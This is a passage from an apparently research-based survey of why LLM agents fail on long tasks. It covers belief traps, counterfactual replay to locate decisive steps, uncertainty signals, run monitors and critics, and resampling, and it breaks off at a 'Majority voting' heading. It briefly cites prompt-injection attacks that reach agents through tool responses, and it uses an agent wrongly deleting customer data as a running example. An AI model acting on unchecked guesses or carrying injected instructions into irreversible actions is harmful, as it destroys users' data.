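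Suppose bucket-b is the staging bucket, but the agent is 99% sure that it is bucket-a. Then Ψ is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Reading the labels would bring Ψ close to 0. But an agent that is already sure has little reason to read them, and may instead count the files in bucket-a or check that it has permission to delete them. Those checks would give much the same results whichever bucket was staging, so Ψ would stay at about 4.6.

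Zou and colleagues prove that an agent gets trapped once Ψ passes a threshold, if its errors in updating its beliefs grow at least in proportion to Ψ. They found this pattern in two Qwen2.5 models on one task, which is modest support for a general claim. The proof also covers only an agent that gets evidence by asking its own questions. In practice, a user or a failed command might supply the missing evidence without the agent asking for it.

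Traps can also damage training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. If the reward comes only at the end, the model may learn to avoid a good early question because 20 useless ones followed it. Zou and colleagues' method, T3, cuts off a training attempt when progress stalls. For example, in a game where the agent guesses a hidden number, T3 stops the attempt as soon as the agent guesses a number that earlier feedback has ruled out.

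Adding T3 to three standard algorithms for training Qwen2.5-7B on five tasks raised 17 of the 18 scores compared and lowered the other by 0.1 points. The median gain was 3.5 points, and training used up to 34% fewer tokens. The biggest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly. In the number game, T3 raised the success rate from 61.3% to 91.4% with the GRPO algorithm, but only from 96.1% to 99.7% with GSPO, which already did well without T3.

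The number game suits T3 because software can list every number that is still possible. Nobody can list every possible explanation in the puzzle about the twins, so Zou and colleagues relied on the judge's feedback about whether a question had helped. T3 operates only during training, so an agent that falls into a trap after release has to recover without it.

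## Are failed runs lost early or gradually?

A run can fail because of one bad step near the start or because of many small mistakes along the way. If a single early premise usually causes the failure, checking it before the agent acts on it would prevent the most failures. If small mistakes accumulate instead, the harness has to monitor the whole run.

Tracking the agent's chance of success can show whether a failed run was lost early or gradually. Let Vₜ be the share of successes if the agent continued many times from step t. In a failed run, Vₜ starts at the agent's average success rate on the task and ends at 0. In the 20-step version of the bucket example, Vₜ starts at 49% and falls to 0 as soon as the agent names the wrong bucket, assuming that nothing later corrects the mistake. Another agent might also start at 49% but lose two or three points at each step. Few researchers have measured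 Vₜ. Most rely on signs of trouble that may appear long before or after Vₜ falls.

### Drift in tool use

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) makes the main case for gradual loss. It analyzes published runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, such as email, calendars and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 pairs of model and task, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 515 (22.5%) had mixed results. Lee compared successful and failed runs within each mixed pair, so neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the differences.

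For each task, Lee listed the usual tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's adherence measures how closely its tools match that list:

adherence = |tools used ∩ usual tools| / |tools used ∪ usual tools|

A run that calls two of the three usual tools and one unusual tool scores 2/4, or 0.5. Across the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average. The next table shows how the gap developed in a sample of 454 pairs. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

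| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that early branching can't explain the failures, because if it did, the gap should be visible from the start. The choice of first tool didn't predict success either, since runs that opened with a less common tool succeeded about as often as the others (51.3% of the time). A call had an 18.1% baseline chance of being unusual, and that chance was 22.7 percentage points higher when the previous call was unusual. Lee takes this as evidence that drift reinforces itself.

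### What tool names leave out

The table is weaker evidence for gradual drift than it seems. The gap is almost the same at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, and the p-value drops below 0.05 because the gap grows by only 0.003. At the halfway point, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.026, so the true gap could be zero or two-thirds of its final size. Most of the growth comes in the last quarter. This may be partly because a successful run has to call the tools that save the result, while a failed run may never reach them.

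Lee's own example looks more like a single wrong turn. The task is to fetch data and write it to a file, which the successful run does in six steps. The failed run makes the same choices for five steps. At step 6, about a sixth of the way through, it switches to a different tool for fetching web pages, then makes 32 more unusual calls without ever writing the file.

Such a turn might barely lower adherence at first. Suppose that halfway through, the successful run has called one of the task's three usual tools, and the failed run has called that tool and the wrong one. They would score 1/3 and 1/4, a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.69 by the end of this example.

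A more basic problem is that adherence depends only on tool names, so a run that empties the wrong bucket can score as well as one that empties the right one.

The clustering of unusual calls also has several possible explanations. An agent that reads ten files with an unusual tool makes ten unusual calls in a row, even if nothing is wrong. Clustering was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). If each call depended only on the one before it, the effect would fade quickly, from 22.7 points on the first call after an unusual one to 5 on the second and 1 on the third. A false premise could sustain a longer series, because it would cause every call made in pursuit of the wrong goal.

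Early faults and late deviation can therefore occur in the same run. An agent might name the wrong bucket at step 2, delete that bucket's files with the usual tools, and start calling unusual ones only when a final check shows that the test data is still there. Adherence would look normal for most of the run. This would also fit the annotated failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run and the failing output came much later.

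Lee also estimates that a monitor that restarted the third of runs with the lowest adherence once they were 75% complete would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested such a monitor. The estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that a restarted run matches the adherence of successful runs on the same task. But a restart is another attempt, and attempts in the mixed pairs succeeded 49% of the time, so a gain of 4 or 5 points seems more realistic. Operators also wouldn't know in advance which tasks have mixed results. In almost two-thirds of all pairs, the model failed all three times, and a restart would probably help much less there.

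### Signs of early commitment

Some evidence for early commitment comes from inside the model. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each by searching for documents. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of internal activations, and measured how alike the hidden states were across runs of the same question. For two runs with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the similarity is

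cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

This is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The researchers average it over all pairs of runs to try to measure convergence, which they call representational commitment.

When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, they tended to be more similar in length. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35, and there was no such link at the first two steps. The correlation was stronger with Qwen2.5-72B (−0.65) and with Llama on another set of questions (−0.83). Since runs averaged about 12 steps, this suggests that agents often settle on a course in the first third of a run.

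It doesn't show that failed runs have gone wrong by then. Much of the similarity arose because the runs had read the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variation better, with a correlation of −0.63, and hidden states added nothing once Mehta and Datta controlled for it. On hard questions the original correlation disappeared. Questions that the model consistently got wrong looked as settled as those it got right. The model answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten, so for most questions the outcome didn't change at any point within a run.

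Mehta and Datta also added an instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Run length varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed (90.8% against 90.2%). Making this agent commit sooner neither helped nor clearly harmed it, though most of its outcomes may already have been determined.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports a more direct link between early hidden states and failure. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, probes that read these states after one round predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 for one small model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, a simulated shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, while for another it was near chance early on. But a probe can do well just by recognizing a hard task, which the agent might fail whatever it did first. For long research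 tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that uncertainty partway through a run is of limited use for predicting failure, and links this to agents switching paths.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where failed web agent runs diverge from successful ones. They built ten simulated websites with 1,800 tasks, and their software records an agent's state, meaning the page it is on and the facts it has seen. For each failed run, they found the last state it shared with a successful run of the same task.

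In some cases the failed run took a wrong branch, most often by opening an item's page. In others the agent stopped too late or too early. Agents that stopped too early had usually still needed to open an item's page or move to another part of the site. Many tasks contain decoys that match the right item in a list of results, and only their own pages show how they differ, for example in who sells them. An agent that picks from the list is therefore guessing, much like the agent with the two buckets.

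These results identify kinds of error, but not how far into a run they occur. An agent that opens the wrong item can still go back, so the last shared state isn't necessarily where it lost its chance to succeed. An agent that finishes before it has enough evidence makes that error in its final action, which can come late in the run.

### Why transcripts can't settle the question

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to labeling finished transcripts applies to timing as much as to causes. A reader who knows that a run failed can trace the failure to a mistake at step 5, even if the agent still had a good chance of noticing the mistake at step 30 and Vₜ stayed high until then. The same mistake may also be common in successful runs. As an example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of multi-agent systems that found frequent verification failures even in runs that succeeded.

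Simple counts can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in the response of an outside service. But 84.6% of all the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks from outside services. Similarly, a finding that most faults enter early means little if agents make most of their important choices early.

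Which step is labeled as the cause of a failure also depends on the benchmark. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 study in which always blaming the last step matched the labels in 67 to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks, but did no better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

### Replaying a run with one change

To find out when an agent lost its chance to succeed, researchers need the same kind of replay used to test for load-bearing premises. They restore the run to an earlier point, change one thing, and compare many continuations with those of a placebo, in which nothing changes. This is called an executed counterfactual because researchers run the alternative instead of imagining it.

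Restoring the state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested saved copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model so that any variation had to come from the environment. Five copies of each of 24 saved states always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed.

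The copies differed from the original because the position in the sequence of random numbers had not been saved. Once the researchers also saved that position, every copy matched. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, and so would comparing final results, since the script retried failed calls and always ended with the same grade. Nobody has measured how much such mismatches affect an agent controlled by a model.

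If researchers correct the sentence about the bucket after the agent has emptied it, the customer data is still gone, so they measure only the effect of what the model reads from then on. To measure the full effect of the guess, they have to restore the run to a point before the deletion.

A single continuation isn't enough, since it may succeed or fail by luck. Fixing the random seed may not remove that luck when the model runs on someone else's servers. In a very small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to such a model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched.

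The placebo, which repeats the agent's own action, can make a large difference. When Canale and Soulis returned to a random step of a failed run and applied it, 27.7% of continuations succeeded.

### The last chance and shared blame

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the problem that resampling one step also redraws every later step, which can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. Suppose the staging bucket is bucket-a, but the agent named bucket-b and failed. If the agent resumes from a greeting it wrote earlier, it will pick the right bucket about 60% of the time, even though the greeting had nothing to do with the failure.

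Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still rescues the run, allowing for statistical error. In this example, that step is the sentence that names the bucket, because runs resumed after it almost never succeed. The latest such step may come long after a run's chance of success began to fall.

Some failures have no single decisive step. Shah built a toy model in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 30%. If both have gone wrong, resampling from the first step redraws both and lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%. Resampling only the second lowers it to 30%. The two reductions, 91 and 70 points, add up to 161, far more than the 91 points to be explained.

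The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the responsibility between the steps. It adds the steps in every possible order and averages each step's contribution. Fixing the first step at its bad value raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30% if the second step is still random, and from 30% to 100% if the second is already fixed. These increases of 21 and 70 percentage points average 45.5, and the second step gets the same share. Shah's estimates from simulated runs were 44 and 45 points.

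The same can happen when an agent guesses the wrong bucket at step 2 and overlooks customer names in the file list at step 15. If avoiding either mistake would have saved the data, the failure has both an early and a late cause. Shah has tested the attribution methods only on such artificial models, so the results don't show how common shared responsibility is in real runs.

### When one lucky repair is enough

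*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,299 failed runs on mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing for the steps responsible for the failure. A language model proposed three replacements for each step, and the step counted as responsible if any of them turned the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 runs (42.7%), usually by changing only a few words. In most repaired runs, only one or two steps counted as responsible, and the researchers conclude that many failures have a local cause.

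One success out of three is a weak test when outcomes are random. Suppose a step is irrelevant and each continuation has a 20% chance of success regardless. At least one of three continuations will succeed 49% of the time, and the step will be counted as responsible. With ten such steps, at least one would almost certainly be counted. The small number of responsible steps per run suggests that lucky successes were less common than in this example, but without a placebo we can't tell how much luck contributed.

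The test was more reliable for programming, where an interpreter could run the corrected code. For the two browsing benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the changed run would have succeeded. In a manual check of 30 repairs per benchmark, about 91% and 86% were genuine. The model that proposed replacements could also see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 points on the search benchmark, where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Many of those repairs may therefore have depended on knowing the answer, which makes them weak evidence of where the agent went wrong.

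### How often one action rescues a run

Canale and Soulis used a stricter test. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and similar work for a simulated online shop. The researchers kept 62 failures. Agents repeated these failures in most fresh attempts and seldom avoided them when they continued from their first irreversible action. Thirteen models each read the failed runs. For every run, each model chose one step and proposed one action to replace it. The score was the gain over the placebo.

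The models' scores ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points, and no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single well-chosen action can therefore rescue many failed runs. The table below groups the proposals by the position of the chosen step.

| Position in the run | Proposals | Success with the original action | Success with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
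| First quarter | 62 | 19% | 66% |
| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% |
| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% |

The best place to repair a run can differ from the place where it went wrong. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or making it pay the right amount could repair the run. The models chose the final step when a run lacked just one action at the end, so the high success rate there doesn't mean that failures usually start at that step.

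In one of their runs, for example, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. It then succeeded in three out of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo.

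Some of the 62 failures involved several separate mistakes. In 13 runs, the final state contained at least three kinds of error, and replacing a single action raised the success rate by only 13 points on average. The average gain was 74 points in 12 runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. Replacing one action is rarely enough when an agent has gone wrong in several ways, whether or not the mistakes share an early cause.

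Intervening early isn't always better, either. In a second experiment, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on the same 62 failures, compared with 45.2 when it read the finished runs. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

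Canale and Soulis selected failures that agents repeat, so their results provide little evidence about failures caused by an unlucky draw. Such failures may make up a larger share of the total as agents improve. In 210 attempts by Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent that succeeded more than 90% of the time, only three failures recurred in fresh attempts. Even those runs succeeded in 60 to 80% of replays.

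### Following the chance of success

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closest to measuring Vₜ. It follows 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps and estimates the chance of success at different points by having the agent continue from each one. The agent's initial success rate on each task was between 25% and 75%, so success and failure were both plausible at the start.

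The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the run, or around step 21 in a run of typical length. Four runs went wrong within the first five steps, and none went wrong only at the last step. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step, but in a quarter of the runs it took 30 steps or more, as the agent's chance of success gradually fell.

Most of these agents lost their chance of success fairly early and quickly, while a substantial minority lost it gradually. The estimates are rough, since some rest on as few as eight continuations. The fitted curves also can't rise, so they can't show an agent partly recovering before it fails again.

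A median of 28% is much earlier than the point where Lee's gap in tool use becomes clear. The two studies cover different tasks, but this order is what we would expect if an agent's chances usually fall before its behavior looks unusual. In 7 of the 47 runs, the agent received no explicit signal of failure after its first edit, and such runs usually ended with a patch that didn't fix the problem.

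## Can uncertainty tell an agent when to check?

Many failed runs can no longer succeed by the time anything looks wrong, so a check usually has to come early to help. But an agent that verified every statement before relying on it would spend most of its run verifying. A common proposal is to measure the agent's uncertainty and check only when that uncertainty passes a threshold.

In the bucket example, suppose the harness triggers a check whenever the entropy of a choice exceeds 0.5 bits. The agent would stop to read the labels when it writes the sentence that names the staging bucket (0.97 bits), but not when it writes the delete command (0.08 bits).

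### Three kinds of signal

Entropy and perplexity both come from the model's token probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, so unlikely tokens raise it. Both take almost no compute, but the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and neither measure separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording.

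Alternatively, the harness can prompt the model for a confidence rating, for example a number from 0 to 100. This method can be used with any model, but the ratings tend to be too high.

The harness can also sample several times and measure how much the results disagree. One such measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. If six of ten samples name bucket-a and four name bucket-b, the entropy is 0.97 bits, however the answers are worded. Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds that actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, two delete commands that differ by one letter can destroy different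 data.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a claim is wrong with probability p, a check catches the mistake with probability q, and catching it avoids a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the agent pays the cost of checking, C, and still loses L if the claim is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to C + p(1 − q)L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

p × q × L > C

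or, written as a threshold on the probability of being wrong, when p > C / (qL). Lin and colleagues trace thresholds of this kind to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. In that rule, too, the threshold depends on the costs and not on the model.

For the two buckets, suppose that reading the labels costs 5 cents and asking the user takes $20 worth of their time. Either check catches a wrong bucket 95% of the time. These figures are invented.

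| Action | Chance of the wrong bucket | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from a check | Read the labels? | Ask the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 40% | $0.10 | $0.04 | No | No |
| Delete, with a backup | 40% | $200 | $76 | Yes | Yes |
| Delete, with a backup | 0.1% | $200 | $0.19 | Yes | No |
| Delete permanently | 0.1% | $100,000 | $95 | Yes | Yes |

An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong should ask the user before a permanent deletion, but not before one it can reverse. For the permanent deletion, asking is worthwhile until the chance of error falls to about 1 in 5,000, and reading the labels is worthwhile until it falls to about 1 in 2 million.

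With stakes this high, the decision hardly depends on a good estimate of p. Even if the harness estimates p at the delete command, where the agent gives the other bucket a probability of 1% instead of 40%, a check saves $950 on average. An operator could require a check before every permanent deletion without measuring uncertainty. The check has to come before the deletion, since q drops to zero once the data is gone.

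The value of q also depends on choosing the right check. Lin and colleagues distinguish doubt about what the user wants, which the user can resolve, from a missing fact, which the agent should look up. A single uncertainty score doesn't distinguish the two. They also describe a method for choosing a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy. A reliable answer to "Which bucket is staging?" would remove all 0.97 bits. "Shall I clear the staging bucket now?" would remove none, because the user would say yes whichever bucket the agent had in mind.

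### Predicting failure partway through a run

The rule needs p for one claim, but most experiments on agents test whether uncertainty predicts that the whole run will fail. *Last Step Matters* does this for long research tasks. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer 200 questions from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions). Each model attempted every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at each step.

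At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark pairs, and it beat the token-probability signals in nearly every pair. Disagreement among the eight finished attempts, measured for two of the models, did slightly worse than stated confidence on the two BrowseComp sets, but its best version did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

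Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% of the run none reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Disagreement among attempts can't help during a run, because it requires finished answers.

The researchers also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence.

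| Model | Research, 20% of the run | Research, halfway | Research, end | Commands, halfway | Commands, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |

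In the main prompt for the research tasks, the researchers asked the model how likely the current step was to return useful information, but they scored its answer against the outcome of the whole run. A model can be right that a search will be useful and still fail the task. Average confidence halfway through was 77% while only 31% of runs succeeded, but these figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The wording doesn't seem to explain the low AUROC, however. The researchers also tested one model on the two BrowseComp sets with two other prompts about whether the current path would lead to the right answer, and the signal was again weak until near the end.

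### Changes of direction

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signals to agents changing direction. The researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The share was 69.7% for the Chinese version and 36.9% for Humanity's Last Exam. These counts are probably low, since the search missed about a quarter of the changes that people found in a sample.

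To answer one question, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and then for both. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these four searches. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 95. A harness that stopped runs when confidence fell would have ended this one just before the agent found the answer.

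In the five steps before an agent's last change of direction, confidence barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps afterward, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose similarly on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change.

But switching direction is probably only part of the explanation. An agent often stops changing direction because it has found something promising, and the steps after its last change are also the closest to its answer. Confidence might become more informative at that point even if the earlier changes weren't what made it less informative before. The signals were also weak early in runs on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected change.

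The command-line tasks fit the researchers' account better. Agents changed direction in half of those runs, about twice per run on average, and confidence halfway through a run was more informative. A command can create or alter files that later steps have to work with, whereas a search leaves the web unchanged. Early mistakes and early doubts about them should therefore affect the outcome more often.

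### Intervening during a run or retrying afterward

*Last Step Matters* also compared two ways of acting on stated confidence. In AUQ, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. In *BrowseConf* (2025), the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again from scratch with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. With two models and all three benchmarks, retrying gave higher accuracy than AUQ for a similar number of steps, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers allowed more retries, up to ten runs in total.

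The quality of the alarms helps explain this. An alarm raised halfway through a run when confidence is below 80% would be right 68% of the time, but about 62% of all runs fail. An alarm raised at the end when confidence is below 90% would be right 88% of the time and catch 76% of failures.

The comparison changes more than the timing, though. A restarted agent also gets a clean context, while an agent that pauses to replan keeps its earlier statements in context. Isolating the effect of timing would have required restarting some agents partway through.

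Retrying also works only if the first attempt did no harm. A research agent can discard a wrong answer and search again, but if an agent empties the wrong storage bucket, even an accurate report of low confidence afterward won't bring the data back.

### Doubtful claims and failing runs

A signal that doesn't predict failure can still help an agent decide what to check. Suppose an agent reads the labels whenever it is unsure which bucket is staging, and the labels are always right. Runs with an uncertain guess would then fail no more often than other runs, so uncertainty would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting failure, even though acting on it had prevented failures. Something similar may happen when research agents change direction. If low confidence makes an agent abandon a bad search and the run then succeeds, low confidence will look like a poor predictor of failure even though it helped.

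The reverse is possible too. Lin and colleagues ran two small models on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. They compared each model's stated chance of success with a baseline that knew only how many steps the agent had taken. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 and stated confidence 0.53. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so runs in which Llama expected to succeed were more likely to fail. The step count predicts failure because agents in trouble use up their steps, but it gives no hint of which claim to check. (On short HotpotQA questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step count was no better than chance and stated confidence did better.)

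The same experiment offers some direct evidence about individual steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could identify the first step that took the agent further away. On average, Qwen stated 86% confidence in that step and Llama stated 84%. Judging by the paper's other figures, Llama's average over all its steps was also roughly 84%, so its confidence barely dropped when it made its first error. A threshold on stated confidence would have missed most of these errors.

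Late in the runs, both models greatly overestimated their chance of finishing the task but underestimated how often their individual steps were correct. To decide whether to check a step, a harness should therefore ask the model about that step rather than rely on its forecast for the whole run, and should measure how accurate the answers are.

Token probabilities look more promising for single claims, at least in plain factual answers. Snel and Oh report an AUROC of about 0.8 at the first token of a hallucinated phrase, much higher than any of the research agents' signals reached halfway through a run. But the harness has to read the signal as the model makes the guess, because it fades within a few tokens. The loss L in the rule depends on how often the rest of a run relies on an agent's uncertain claims, which none of these experiments measures.

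### Combining signals across steps

Some recent methods use patterns across a run instead of a single number. In a small test in *Last Step Matters*, a second model, GLM-5.1, acted as a monitor, reading GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

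Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, combine signals more systematically with a method called RUPA. It treats a run as a network in which each step has links to earlier ones. Entropy sets the initial uncertainty of the model's own steps, while error messages, empty results and conflicting feedback set it for the responses from tools. Each step then inherits some uncertainty from the steps it has links to. A link counts for more if the agent is repeating itself or reacting to an error than if one step merely follows another, and it weakens with distance. The score for step t is

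Rₜ = Uₜ + Hₜ

where Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty and Hₜ is what it inherits. A confident delete command could therefore still get a high score because of an uncertain guess shortly before it.

For each of six models, RUPA had the highest average AUROC across three benchmarks, though it didn't have the highest score on every benchmark. Its lead over the best earlier method was small, between 0.01 and 0.05. It also outperformed the other methods when given only the beginning of a run, but the paper reports this test only for MiniMax-M2.7.

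Ma and colleagues then used the score to choose actions. At each step, the agent sampled several candidates and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 21.3% with this method, compared with 10.5% when it picked a candidate at random and 14.1% when it chose by entropy alone. The benchmark is small, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but success also rose for the other three models tested.

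RUPA's AUROC for predicting Qwen3.5-27B's failures on that benchmark was only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Yet using RUPA scores to compare actions within a run doubled the agent's success rate.

### When an alarm does harm

Under the rule above, a check's only downside is the resources it uses, but an alarm can also disrupt an agent that was doing well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on a test set of only 21 new tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the context.

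On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version. Two other models lost up to 7 points, and none gained. Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. If a share p of runs would fail without it, the success rate changes by

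p × r − (1 − p) × d

so the intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). This was the best of four versions, so the p-value makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

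Part of the 56% is probably luck, because an agent that rarely succeeds would fail some of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again, even without an intervention. The net change in success is still a fair comparison, but r and d don't measure the effect of the intervention alone.

The agent received warnings that it would probably fail, but they didn't identify a claim to check. Chen and colleagues also found that a general warning about errors worked less well than a request to find them. So the harm on HotpotQA is evidence against vague warnings, but a specific instruction such as "read the labels on both buckets" may not cause the same harm.

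*Learn then Bet* (2026) offers statistical guarantees on a monitor's false-alarm rate, but notes that an intervention's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) address that gap in *Calibration Is Not Control* by training a controller on the effects of interventions. They restored ALFWorld runs to earlier points and tried continuing, quitting and handing over to an expert. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases, and quitting was best in 48% because the task was already lost. Better calibration can't separate those cases because it changes the risk estimates without changing their order.

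With everything else fixed, training the controller on the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure cut its average shortfall from the best available action by about 80%. The researchers then tested controllers on 300 new tasks, with small models as the agents and GPT-5.4 as the expert.

| When the agent hands over | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| When failure seems likely | 48% | 37% |
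| When handing over seems likely to help | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The better controller succeeded more often with fewer handovers. It could also quit tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of quitting at the right time from the benefit of better handovers. Under the paper's scoring, where a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, the controller did only slightly better than an agent that quits every task immediately.

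Gains were much smaller on GSM8K and HotpotQA, where the only available check was for the same model to verify its answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that check with the correct answer, the controller's advantage on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak check had been limiting it. On HotpotQA, the advantage rose only from 0.043 to 0.052.

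## When does sampling again help?

A check that relies on the same model may repeat the model's mistake. A harness can instead have the model produce several attempts and compare them, or throw away an attempt and try again. The four main ways to do this differ in which earlier premises the new attempt inherits.

| Procedure | What stays fixed | The guess about the staging bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over complete runs | The request, the model and the starting state | Each run makes its own guess |
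| Voting at each step | Everything in the context up to that step | Once the guess is in the context, every candidate builds on it |
| Returning to an earlier point | The context and environment up to that point | The guess survives if the agent returns to a point after it |
| Restarting from nothing | The request, the model and whatever the agent changed or saved outside its context | The new run guesses again, unless a memory file contains the old guess |

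In the bucket example, the delete command targets bucket-a with probability 0.99 once the guess is in the context. Five votes on that command would all choose bucket-a 95% of the time, even if bucket-a holds the customer data. To resample the choice of bucket, the harness has to resume from before the guess.

### Majority voting

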